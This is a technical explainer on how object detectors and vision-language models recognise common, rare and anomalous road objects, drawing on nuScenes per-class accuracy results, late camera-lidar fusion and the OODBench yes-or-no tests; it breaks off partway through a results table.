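# How multimodal models handle common, rare and anomalous objects in road scenes

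## Common, rare and anomalous objects, and the models that must recognise them

Automated vehicles rely on a constantly updated list of the objects around them, with each object's type, position, size and speed. Perception models produce this list from camera images and, in many vehicles, from radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers train the models on recorded drives in which human annotators have marked objects with a box or an outline and a class name. Some classes appear far more often than others in these recordings. nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, uses ten classes to evaluate detectors. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) reports 121,861 objects in the dataset's validation split, of which 53,043 are cars and 23,500 are pedestrians, together 63 per cent of the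 total. A model trained on such recordings may have tens of thousands of examples of cars but no examples of rare objects such as a mattress.

### What makes an object common, rare or anomalous

A common object belongs to a class with many labelled training examples, such as a car or an adult pedestrian. A rare object belongs to a class that is on the label list but has few examples, such as a stroller or an animal. An anomalous object belongs to none of the classes a model learned to recognise. A mattress in the lane is usually an anomalous object. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many classes that each appear rarely.

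Whether an object is common, rare or anomalous depends on a label list and a body of training data. Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street images, has 19 evaluation classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) labels as an anomaly any object that clearly fits none of these classes. *OoDIS* (2024), a later benchmark that uses some of the same images, gives a deer and a cardboard box as typical examples. A kangaroo is anomalous by the same rule, and *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) counts kangaroos and wild boars among the "out-of-label" hazards in its dashcam videos. But if a model was trained on captioned pictures from the web, its training data very probably includes many kangaroos identified by name, though few photographed from inside a vehicle.

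The list of classes can also change while the images stay the same. Waymo's panoramic street recordings come with 28 evaluated classes, including birds and ground animals. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) builds a new test on those recordings but keeps only 22 classes, dropping both animal classes. A dog crossing the road therefore has a class only in the original list.

Even with a fixed list of classes, the line between known and anomalous objects is unclear. LostAndFound, an older dataset of road obstacles, counts children and bicycles as anomalies although the Cityscapes training images contain both, so Chan and colleagues had to filter out the LostAndFound images that show them. They also point to vans and rickshaws, which may or may not count as cars. They therefore added a second task, obstacle segmentation, in which a model marks anything that blocks the drivable surface,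 whatever its class. This is arguably more useful for a vehicle about to hit something, but it doesn't predict how the object will behave, and a deer calls for different caution than a tree stump.

### Semantic and covariate shift

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. Data can be OOD in two ways, which *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates with a model trained to drive in sunshine. Covariate shift is a change in how known kinds of object look, such as cars in snow. Semantic shift is the appearance of a new kind of object, such as a deer when the training data had none.

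*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift, using x for an image and y for its label. Semantic shift introduces labels that had probability zero in training, P(y) = 0. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(x), but not the probability of a label given the image, P(y | x).

A model should still report the snow-covered car as a car, but it should not force the deer into a class it knows. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing benchmarks either left out unusual-looking images of known classes or counted them as OOD. It also reports that the leading OOD detectors of the time lost much of their accuracy when tests included such images as known classes. Such a detector might flag every car in a snowstorm as OOD.

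Both definitions assume that somebody knows the training data. This assumption usually fails for a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Lin and colleagues give two reasons. First, most leading VLMs are closed or release only their parameters, so an outsider cannot check whether the training data included mattresses on motorways. Second, a VLM has no finite class list. Its concepts come from free text and shade into one another, so "a label with probability zero" no longer has a clear meaning. Collecting ever stranger objects does not solve the problem, because nobody can verify that they were absent from the training data.

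Researchers have responded by changing the definition of OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the field now treats as OOD anything that belongs to none of the class names the user supplies. A kangaroo is therefore OOD unless the user lists "kangaroo", however well or poorly the model knows kangaroos. For VLMs that answer questions, the paper describes a further change, to testing whether the model withholds an answer when the right one is missing from the options, when the options are unrelated to the question, or when the question does not fit the picture. Lin and colleagues instead use how weakly an object is tied to its scene or how far its form departs from the usual. A claim that a VLM "handles OOD objects" is therefore hard to interpret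 without knowing which definition the tester used.

### Four kinds of model and one mattress

In this field, "multimodal" can mean combining images with text, as a VLM does, or using several sensors, which is what vehicle engineers more often mean. AlShami and colleagues, for example, call nuScenes multimodal because it includes lidar, radar and camera data. Sensor fusion, which combines camera images with lidar or radar measurements in one system, is multimodal in the second sense. The system of Deniz and Koçyiğit is multimodal in both senses because it uses text prompts to identify objects in camera images and lidar points to locate them in space. Replacing distances estimated from the images with measured ones raised its overall score on nuScenes from 0.183 to 0.298, on a scale from 0 to 1.

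Suppose now that a mattress has fallen off a van and lies flat in the lane ahead.

**A detector with a fixed class list** takes camera images, lidar points or both, and outputs boxes, each with one class from the list and a confidence score. It has no class for the mattress, so it either produces no box or gives the box a wrong label, perhaps "barrier". The confidence score may not reveal the error, because Chan and colleagues note that networks with closed class lists tend to be overconfident on objects absent from their training data.

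**An open-vocabulary detector** takes an image and a list of words, and outputs boxes or masks for the objects the words name. It usually turns each image region and each word into a vector, then gives the region the word whose vector is most similar. It has a fair chance of detecting a mattress if "mattress" is on the list, but otherwise it is as limited to its list as a closed-set detector. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) showed this limitation on everyday photographs. The researchers ran seven detectors on each picture twice, the second time with the names of all labelled objects in the picture removed from the list, so that every detection in that run had to be an error. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95 per cent of the correct detections also kept so many of these errors that at best 22 per cent of the remaining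 detections were correct. A longer list is not a simple fix. In the same study, image classifiers got worse at handling both known and unknown classes as the researchers added names.

Those detectors are now old, but newer models have the same difficulty. Mohan and colleagues inserted about 670 different digital objects into real Waymo recordings and gave five open-vocabulary models general prompts such as "debris", "obstacle" and "road hazard". Four of the five scored 1 or less out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the inserted objects with outlining them. The fifth, ODISE, reached 30.9, but its score varied substantially with the choice of words. The best model built to flag unknown objects reached 34.6, though unlike the open-vocabulary models it had trained on Waymo images. Wording also matters for familiar objects. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that the prompt "person" also picked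 out people on billboards, so they changed it to "pedestrian". Some detectors need no prompt, but the one that *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) describes, YOLOE, still relies on a list, because it matches objects against a built-in vocabulary of fixed size.

**A VLM** takes one or more images and a question and produces text. Asked what is lying in the lane, it can answer "a mattress" even if nobody has supplied that word. Its answer doesn't give the object's position in metres, so another component has to locate the object. The model may also answer questions it should decline. In the 2024 results that Miyai and colleagues summarise, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two leading open models at the time, completely failed to withhold answers to unanswerable questions. GPT-4V did better but did not eliminate the problem. Newer models have replaced all three.

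Engineers also combine object detectors with language models. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, used an open-vocabulary detector to list the objects in a scene, then passed the list to language models, which judged whether anything was anomalous. The detector searched for phrases written to fit the test scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". A vehicle on the road would not have a phrase prepared for an unexpected object such as a mattress.

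**An anomaly segmenter** gives every pixel in an image a score, and pixels above a threshold count as part of an anomalous object. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, compute the score as 1 minus the pixel's best match with any known class. To illustrate with invented numbers, asphalt that matches "road" at 0.95 scores 0.05, while a mattress whose best match is 0.30 scores 0.70. The segmenter thus marks the mattress without naming it, which is enough for braking but not for judging whether the object is soft or about to move. Segmenters typically err by raising false alarms. He and colleagues report that many earlier methods flag clouds and trees because their texture varies. A second model can name the object that the first one finds. *Identifying the Unknown* describes such a pair for a robot that handles objects.

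The mattress can defeat a vehicle in three ways, and they need different repairs.

- The model does not detect it. There is no box, no marked pixel and no mention in the answer, and the vehicle drives on as though the lane were clear.
- The model detects it but misnames it. The harm depends on the wrong name: "barrier" would probably still make the vehicle brake, while "plastic bag" might not.
- The model names it correctly and the vehicle does the wrong thing, for instance by swerving into an occupied lane.

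An anomaly segmenter cannot misname an object, because it does not assign names. For an open-vocabulary detector, misnaming may be the main failure. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that their detector covered 84 per cent of the objects within range with a correctly named mask. They attributed its results on the weakest classes to wrong names and difficult geometry rather than to missed objects. Their results cover only the ten nuScenes classes, which do not include mattresses.

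Loukas and colleagues sort twelve awkward road situations by the part of the vehicle they affect. They assign five to perception alone, including one in which the system mistook train wagons at a level crossing for buses. Six involve both perception and planning. Only one involves planning alone, in which the vehicle stopped before a traffic officer and could not interpret his gestures. The twelve are hand-picked, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs in traffic.

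### Recall, precision and average precision

Recall is the share of real objects that a model finds. Precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. Suppose a test set contains four strollers and a detector reports five. The table lists these five reports in order of confidence.

| Report | Confidence | Real stroller? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
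| 2 | 0.81 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.77 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4 across all five reports. If the engineers discard reports with a confidence below 0.70, precision rises to 2/3 and recall drops to 2/4. Both figures therefore depend on where they set the threshold.

Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall for a single class. The simplest form adds the precision at each correct report and divides the sum by the number of real objects: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.60. The zero is for the stroller that the detector never found. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve, and they usually average AP over the classes, which introduces further problems.

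They also differ in what counts as finding an object. Miller and colleagues require the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. nuScenes measures the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground and averages the AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A stroller whose box centre is 1.5 metres off counts as missed at the 0.5 and 1 metre limits and as found at the 2 and 4 metre limits.

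The three failures differ in their effect on AP. An undetected stroller lowers recall for strollers. A stroller reported as a bicycle also lowers recall for strollers, and it adds a false positive to the bicycle class. A wrong manoeuvre after a correct detection does not change AP. nuScenes has no class for mattresses, so the mattress has no AP there, and a detector that reports it as one of the ten classes produces a false positive. *OoDIS* instead puts all anomalous objects into a single outlier class and computes AP for that class, so a model gets credit for finding the mattress whether or not it can name it.

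## Per-class accuracy of object detectors on fleet recordings

Computing AP for a class requires labels for that class. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) therefore ruled out the KITTI and Waymo datasets, whose 3D boxes cover only three common classes. nuScenes has 3D boxes for 23 classes, including children, strollers and debris. The studies below all use nuScenes or its companion set of still images.

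### What nuScenes labels and what its benchmark scores

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours of driving. The recording vehicles carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, which together covered 360 degrees. Of the scenes, 700 are for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). Annotators drew boxes on two frames per second, according to *CLIP-BEVFormer* (Pan, Yaman and colleagues, 2024). A car that stays in view for ten seconds therefore contributes about 20 boxes, so the dataset has many more boxes than objects.

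*Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counts the distinct objects in the nuScenes training and validation scenes. These contain 27,701 cars and 10,690 adults, but only 141 children, 63 strollers, 52 animals, 34 police officers and 2 ambulances. The paper estimates that a fleet would have to record about 15,000 hours to collect as many police cars as nuScenes has ordinary cars.

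The official detection benchmark has ten classes, which its designers made from 14 of the 23. They merged adults, children, police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian", and two kinds of bus into "bus". They left out the other nine classes: strollers, debris, animals, wheelchairs, ambulances, police cars, bicycle racks, personal mobility devices such as scooters and skateboards, and "pushable-pullable" objects such as shopping carts and wheeled bins.

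The merger hides errors on children almost completely. The validation scenes contain 1,927 pedestrians, of whom 19 are children. If children stay in view about as long as adults, a detector that missed every child would lose about 1 per cent of its pedestrian recall. Results that researchers call "long-tail" may not cover these classes either. For example, Pan and colleagues report long-tail results on nuScenes only for the ten official classes.

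### Retraining detectors on the rare classes

Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained four detectors on 18 classes, which include child, police officer, stroller and debris, but not animal. PointPillars and CenterPoint use lidar, FCOS3D uses cameras, and TransFusion uses both. All four are now several years old.

The classes fall into three groups by number of boxes. The "many" group has more than 50,000 boxes per class and covers cars, adults, trucks, barriers and traffic cones. The "medium" group has 5,000 to 50,000 per class. The "few" group has fewer than 5,000 per class and covers children, strollers, debris, police officers, emergency vehicles and personal mobility devices.

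After plain retraining, CenterPoint reached an AP of 82.4 for cars and 81.2 for adults, on a scale from 0 to 100. It reached only 0.1 for children and 0.1 for strollers.

The detector's design caused part of the problem. The original CenterPoint has separate output stages, called heads, for groups of classes with similar shapes. Pedestrians share a head with traffic cones, for example, because both are tall and thin. Each head has several layers of its own, so a head for strollers and debris has very few examples from which to learn those layers. Peri and colleagues replaced these heads with a single large one, in which each class has its own final layer and shares all the others.

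The new version of the detector also compares overlapping boxes only when they belong to the same class. Within each head, the original version kept the more confident of two overlapping boxes even when their classes differed. Rare classes get lower confidence on average, so a common object's box would often have removed a rare object's.

With the single head, AP rose from 0.1 to 4.3 for strollers, from 1.1 to 4.3 for debris and from 0.1 to 10.3 for emergency vehicles. AP for cars also rose, to 88.1.

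The next change gave every object three labels. A stroller, for instance, also counted as a pedestrian and as an object. The shared layers could therefore use thousands of examples of adults to learn features that also help detect strollers. AP rose to 8.7 for strollers and from 22.2 to 25.3 for construction workers. A different training schedule, which stopped oversampling rare objects in the final rounds, raised the "few" average from 4.3 to 7.4 but lowered the "many" average from 77.1 to 73.8.

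None of the changes to the head or the labels helped with children, whose AP stayed at 0.1 until the researchers added a camera detector, FCOS3D. They ran it alongside the lidar detector, CenterPoint, and deleted every lidar detection that had no camera detection within a set distance. This raised child AP to 5.3 and stroller AP to 31.6. FCOS3D detected rare classes poorly by itself, with a "few" average of 2.9. But it tended to classify objects correctly and misplace them, while CenterPoint tended to do the reverse, so an object on which both agreed was much more likely to be real.

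### Partial credit for confusing related classes

Reporting a child as an adult is usually less dangerous than missing the child. Peri and colleagues therefore added a second measure, hierarchical AP, which uses the nuScenes class tree. In this tree, child and adult are siblings under "pedestrian", while child and car meet only at the root, "object".

The measure has three levels. For the class "child", they work as follows:

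- At the strictest level, a "child" report is correct only if it lands on a child. This is ordinary AP.
- At the next level, "child" reports that land on a sibling class, such as an adult, drop out of the calculation and count neither for nor against the detector.
- At the most lenient level, "child" reports on any labelled object drop out, and only reports on empty space remain as errors.

Suppose a test set contains two children, and a detector issues five "child" reports. From most to least confident, they mark an adult, a child, an adult, an empty stretch of pavement and the other child. By the simple formula used earlier, ordinary AP is (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45. Without the two reports on adults, AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

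For the best detector in the 2022 study, child AP rose from 5.3 to 15.2 at the sibling level and to 16.9 at the most lenient level. Stroller AP rose from 31.6 to 37.7 and then to 38.8. Most of the forgiven errors therefore involved closely related classes, and confusion lowered AP more for children than for strollers. Peri and colleagues conclude that detectors often find rare objects but label them as a sibling class.

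Hierarchical AP supports this only in part. It does not penalize an adult reported as a child, but it counts a child reported as an adult as a missed child at every level. The 83-point gap between 16.9 and a perfect score therefore includes children labelled "adult", children with no box, "child" boxes on empty space, and boxes too far from the child, and hierarchical AP cannot separate these errors.

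The researchers also tallied which names the detector gave to which objects. It most often gave rare objects the name of the dominant class in their branch, such as "adult" for a police officer and "car" for an emergency vehicle. The tally covered only objects with a matching detection, so it doesn't show how many objects the detector missed.

How much misnaming matters also depends on the object. An adult usually pushes a stroller, and Peri and colleagues concede that detecting the adult may then be enough to drive safely, but it isn't enough if the stroller is unattended.

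### How camera and lidar detections are combined

Ma and colleagues, who include all four researchers who wrote the 2022 study, developed the camera filter into a fuller, six-step method called late fusion. They have since added comparisons with detectors from 2025 and 2026 to their paper.

1. A lidar detector produces boxes in three dimensions, and a separate image detector produces flat boxes in the camera picture. The two need no joint training.
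2. The software projects each lidar box onto the picture, using the known positions of the sensors.
3. It pairs a lidar box with a camera box if the two overlap enough.
4. It discards camera boxes without a partner, and multiplies the confidence of lidar boxes without a partner by 0.4.
5. If the two detectors name a paired object differently, the result takes its position from the lidar and its name and confidence from the camera.
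6. If they agree on the name, the software first rescales both confidence scores to make them comparable, then combines them.

The combination in the last step follows from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the two detectors err independently for a given class c:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

If the camera gives "stroller" a score of 0.6 and the lidar gives it 0.3, the combined score is 0.9 with p(c) = 0.2 and 0.36 with p(c) = 0.5. Agreement between the two sensors therefore counts for more when a class has a low p(c). For each class, the researchers chose the p(c) that gave the highest AP on validation data, rather than using the class's frequency. If they reported results on the same scenes, the results for the smallest classes are somewhat inflated.

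The table compares CenterPoint, using the single head described above, with the full late-fusion system, which pairs CenterPoint with the image detector Co-DINO. The AP values come from Peri et al. and Ma et al., and the counts of distinct objects come from Liu et al. The emergency vehicle category combines police cars and ambulances.

| Class | Objects in training | Objects in validation | AP, lidar only | AP, lidar and camera |
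|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 23,158 | 4,543 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Adult | 8,870 | 1,820 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | 457 | 85 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| Debris | 124 | 40 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| Child | 122 | 19 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 55 | 8 | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 31 | 3 | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 25 | 3 | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Personal mobility | 20 | 4 | 0.1 | 42.3 |

Adding a camera to lidar greatly improves accuracy for every rare class but barely changes it for cars. Small objects return few lidar points, and Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to find strollers in lidar data. Children remain hard to detect with a camera too, and the researchers suggest this is because a small child close to the camera looks much like a tall adult further away. Debris has the lowest AP in the table, although it has about as many training objects as the child class. Liu and colleagues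 note that debris includes rubbish bags, temporary road signs and branches, which have no common shape.

More than a quarter of the gain in the "few" average came from additional labelled pictures rather than from the second sensor. Adding Co-DINO raised the average from 4.3 to 16.9, and training Co-DINO on nuImages as well raised it to 23.5. nuImages is a separate set of about 93,000 labelled pictures from the same six cameras, and *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it as more varied than the nuScenes recordings. Rescaling the scores and combining them by the formula brought the average to 29.2.

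Adding a camera improves accuracy on the "few" classes much less when a detector trains on camera and lidar data jointly than when separate detectors are combined by late fusion. CMT, a 2023 detector trained jointly, averages 4.8 on these classes, against 1.1 for its lidar-only version. When Ma and colleagues combined that lidar-only version with the camera detector Co-DINO by late fusion, the average was 29.2. Matching the two detectors' boxes in 3D space instead of on the image reduced the average to 9.3, because converting 2D camera boxes to 3D introduces position errors.

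One experiment helps show whether detectors miss rare objects or misname them. When Ma and colleagues replaced the image detector's output with the annotators' boxes and labels, the "few" average rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Late fusion never adds an object that the lidar detector has not already proposed, so CenterPoint must have placed a box near most of the rare objects. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the image detector, which misses or misnames objects that the lidar detector has located. This is stronger evidence than hierarchical AP, but "located" is a generous term here because CenterPoint can produce an almost unlimited number of boxes, many of them false, and a vehicle could not brake for all of them.

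Late fusion also depends on well-aligned sensors. Errors of up to 4 degrees in the assumed camera orientation reduced the overall average from 57.0 to 51.3. Late fusion takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card if the two detectors run in parallel, which would be slow for a moving vehicle.

### Should the camera be able to add objects?

*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues against the rule that discards unpaired camera boxes. The rule assumes that the lidar detector has already proposed nearly every object, which the paper says is untrue of small or distant objects with few lidar returns.

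Their own detector, first presented in 2025, can start from the camera image alone. It finds objects with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector trained on more than ten billion image-text pairs. A second model estimates the distance of every pixel, which gives each object a rough position in space. The detector then searches the lidar data along the line of sight for the exact position, and a final stage refines the proposals from both sensors together.

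Ma and colleagues' own results contain evidence for the objection. With late fusion, AP for adults is 90.2 within 30 metres and 63.9 beyond that. For children it falls from 37.0 to 1.5, and for personal mobility devices from 48.9 to zero. The paper also shows heavily hidden cars that the camera detector found and the fusion software discarded. However, late fusion still has a slightly higher average than FOMO-3D on the rare classes, 29.2 against 27.6. The ability to add objects from the camera therefore does not yet give a visible advantage in the averages, perhaps because the added objects bring false alarms and position errors.

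### Results from 2025 and 2026, and a second fleet

Ma and colleagues retrained newer detectors on the same 18 classes. The table gives average AP for each group of classes.

| Detector | Year | Sensors | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 2021 | lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| FSHNet | 2025 | lidar | 79.2 | 47.6 | 3.3 |
| DenseBEV | 2026 | camera | 54.9 | 33.1 | 4.7 |
| CCF | 2026 | both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
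| FOMO-3D | 2025 | both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion with Co-DINO | updated 2026 | both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

In the four years between CenterPoint and FSHNet, lidar detectors improved on common objects but not on rare ones. Only the two systems designed for rare classes exceed 10 in the last column, and both use image detectors trained on data beyond the nuScenes recordings. Even these two score more than 50 points lower on the "few" group than on the "many" group.

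A single average conceals most of this. CenterPoint scores 66.6 on the ten official classes and 39.2 on the 18.

Argoverse 2, a dataset from another fleet, has 26 evaluated classes, and its most common class has 2,500 times as many annotations as its rarest, compared with 1,670 times in nuScenes. Yet detectors do better on its rare classes than on those in nuScenes. Within 50 metres, CenterPoint averages 30.2 on the "few" group, CCF 37.6 and late fusion 45.3. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. If so, the number of examples matters more than the ratio between common and rare classes, but controlled experiments are needed to settle this. The gap between common and rare classes is still large, since CCF averages 81.8 on the "many" group, against 37.6 on the "few" group.

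### Vision-language detectors with a few examples

Instead of collecting thousands of examples of strollers, developers can start with a model trained on web images and show it a few. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on nuImages, with 18 classes and usually ten labelled examples of each. The results date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-4o. The figures are for 2D boxes in images, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

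| Method | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, class names only | 12.1 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| GLIP, class names only | 17.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 | 8.4 |
| MQ-GLIP, names and ten example images | 21.4 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o, naming regions proposed by another detector | 10.0 | 16.8 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| Winner of a 2024 competition on this test | 45.4 | 64.3 | 53.4 | 20.2 |

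Training on web data clearly helps. Conventional few-shot detectors, which learn from a limited set of base classes before they see the examples, scored below 3 overall. But every method in the table does much worse on rare classes than on common ones. The winning team did not disclose its method, so the reason for its lead is unknown.

GPT-4o had to name cropped image regions supplied by the detector Detic. It often gave a wrong name with high confidence, and its overall AP was lower than Detic's 14.4. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues added a classifier for cropped regions to CenterPoint, overall AP fell from 39.2 to 34.0. They suspect that cropping removes context that helps identify an object.

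Some of the low scores arise because annotators and detectors include different things in the box for the same label. nuImages annotators had to label the cab of a lorry as "truck" and its trailer as a separate object, whereas a VLM-based detector draws one box around the whole vehicle. They also had to include the rider in the box for a bicycle, while the detector boxes only the bicycle. In both cases the detector names the object correctly by ordinary usage, but its box may overlap too little with the annotators' box to count as a match. The evaluation then records one missed object and one false positive.

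"Debris" is harder still, since the word covers objects as different as a rubbish bin and a tree branch. When Madan and colleagues added GPT-4o's descriptions of the example images to the prompt for MQ-GLIP, AP for pushable-pullable objects rose from 3.6 to 15.3, but AP for debris did not change. An AP of 5 may therefore have a different explanation for debris than for strollers, because most people would agree on what a stroller is.

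The choice of examples also matters. Stroller AP was 13.1 with five randomly chosen pictures of strollers and 18.5 with the set of five that worked best on held-out data. The best set showed large strollers in full view, while many strollers in the random set were small, blurred or partly hidden.

Few-shot training can also teach a model to ignore rare objects. The example images for cars have labels only for cars, and standard training treats everything else in them as background, including any strollers. When Madan and colleagues corrected for this, Detic's overall AP rose from 16.1 to 17.2.

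### Unlabelled objects and very small classes

A detector loses no AP by ignoring an object outside the annotated classes, so AP on fleet recordings measures accuracy on rare objects but not on anomalous ones. Extending the list from ten classes to 18 covers more objects, but still not all of them. A mattress in the lane is anomalous under the official ten classes and would probably count as debris under the longer list, but a dog has no class in either. Ma and colleagues leave objects of unknown classes to future work.

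Some listed classes also have few or no objects to test on. The validation scenes contain 3 animals, 2 police cars, 1 ambulance and no wheelchairs. Liu and colleagues considered the official validation set unconvincing for rare classes and moved some objects into it from the training set.

Box counts can make these tests look larger than they are. A stroller that stays in view for a whole scene yields about 40 boxes, so eight strollers could yield up to 320. But the boxes of one stroller show the same object in the same street, and a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Adding or removing one stroller can therefore change the AP considerably, and none of the per-class figures above comes with a confidence interval. The late-fusion results probably show this effect. Stroller AP is 42.0 within 30 metres and 40.5 beyond, while AP for almost every other class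 drops sharply with distance. Strollers are hardly easier to recognise from afar than adults, so the figure beyond 30 metres probably reflects one or two favourable recordings.

Rarity is also confounded with visibility in these scenes. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the stroller samples in the official validation set are less than 40 per cent visible. A low stroller AP may therefore be partly due to parked cars and other obstructions, which would also make an adult hard to detect.

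## Yes-or-no tests of vision-language models on weakly recognised objects

A VLM that answers in words outputs no bounding boxes, so AP does not apply. Researchers can instead ask it whether a picture contains a given kind of object. OODBench, the 2026 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, consists of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that image-text models recognise only weakly. About 21,600 more questions cover other image-class pairs for comparison.

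### How the researchers selected the items

The images come from four labelled datasets. Two of them, COCO and LVIS, contain everyday photographs. The driving images are 6,019 front-camera frames from the nuScenes validation scenes and the left-camera images from the Cityscapes validation set.

The researchers rewrote the labels in ordinary English, so that "human.pedestrian.adult" became "adult pedestrian". They deleted the nuScenes label "debris" because they considered it unclear, but kept "animal". Their Cityscapes list includes roads, buildings, vegetation and poles as well as vehicles and people.

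CLIP and BLIP-2, a newer image-text model, then scored how well each class name fitted each image. A scorer flags a pair of image x and class c in either of two cases:

- The score S(x, c) is below a threshold T, which the researchers set at 0.05.
- Another class scores higher on the same image, so that S(x, c) minus the highest score of any other class is negative.

If only one scorer flags the pair, it goes into a group called OOD-S, for "simple". If both flag it, it goes into OOD-H, for "hard". For example, CLIP might give "traffic cone" a score of 0.03 for a street picture that contains one, while BLIP-2 gives it 0.60, its highest score for that picture. Only CLIP flags this pair, so it goes into OOD-S. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged pairs by hand.

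If applied literally, the ranking rule would flag all but one of the classes in every picture, since only one can score highest. The researchers probably applied it more narrowly. When they lowered T from 0.05 to 0.005 on the nuScenes images, the number of OOD-H questions fell from 9,882 to 4,274. Lowering T would have had little effect if the ranking rule already flagged nearly every class.

The in-distribution (ID) group consists of randomly paired images and classes, excluding the flagged pairs. It is unclear from this description whether the class is always present in the image. If it is sometimes absent, the ID scores reflect both how well the models find objects that are present and how well they reject ones that are absent.

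### What a low score means

CLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a batch of captions. Lin and colleagues show that a perfectly trained model of this kind would give image x and caption c the score

f(x, c) = τ · log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, expresses how much more likely the image makes the caption. If traffic cones appear in 1 per cent of all captions and in 10 per cent of the captions that suit this image, the logarithm is log 10, or about 2.3. If the image makes a mention of cones no more likely than usual, it is 0.

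A low score therefore suggests that captions of such a picture would seldom mention the object, even though it may be in plain view. The scores are also better suited to comparing classes within one picture than to applying a single threshold to all pictures, because b(x) varies between pictures. A common threshold makes sense only after rescaling the scores within each picture.

The researchers define an OOD object as one that is weakly tied to its scene or unusual in form, and selecting objects by low score fits that definition. A bicycle leaning against a wall behind a bus would be weakly tied to a street scene, and one of the researchers' examples of unusual form is a skateboard made of cake.

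Most OODBench items are thus common objects that appear out of context or in an unusual form. None is anomalous in the sense used so far, because every class name comes from an existing label list. Some nuScenes classes on the list are rare, but OODBench reports results by image collection, not by class, so there is no separate figure for animals or children. The list keeps "animal", but this probably makes little difference because the nuScenes validation scenes contain only three animals. A mattress in the lane has no class because "debris" was removed from the list.

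The selection rules also set no minimum for an object's size or visibility. A distant cone mostly hidden behind a van can be included in the test if it is labelled in the dataset, and a person might miss it too.

### Two opposite questions about each object

For every pair, the researchers asked "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?". The right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. If the answers are not balanced in this way, a model can score well without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready* (2025) reports accuracy above 90 per cent on one driving question set with no visual information.

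Suppose the picture does contain a traffic cone. Four combinations of answers are possible.

| Does it contain a cone? | Does it not contain a cone? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 |
| yes | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 |

A model that consistently answers as if there were no cone gets both questions wrong. Accuracy below 50 per cent is therefore a sign of systematic misses, while accuracy near 50 per cent may only reflect a tendency to answer "no" to both.

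Every OOD-S and OOD-H item contains the named object, so recall on these items is the share of objects whose presence the model confirms when asked directly. Accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negated questions the model answers correctly. A wrong "yes" can only come from a negated question, so precision does not measure how often a model reports objects that aren't there.

### Results for ten models

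The table below gives percentages for all four image collections combined. Lin and colleagues' summary table swaps precision and recall for DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Qwen2.5-VL, as their separate results for the four collections show. The recall figures below correct this.

| Model | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD-S | Accuracy, OOD-H | Recall, ID | Recall, OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 |
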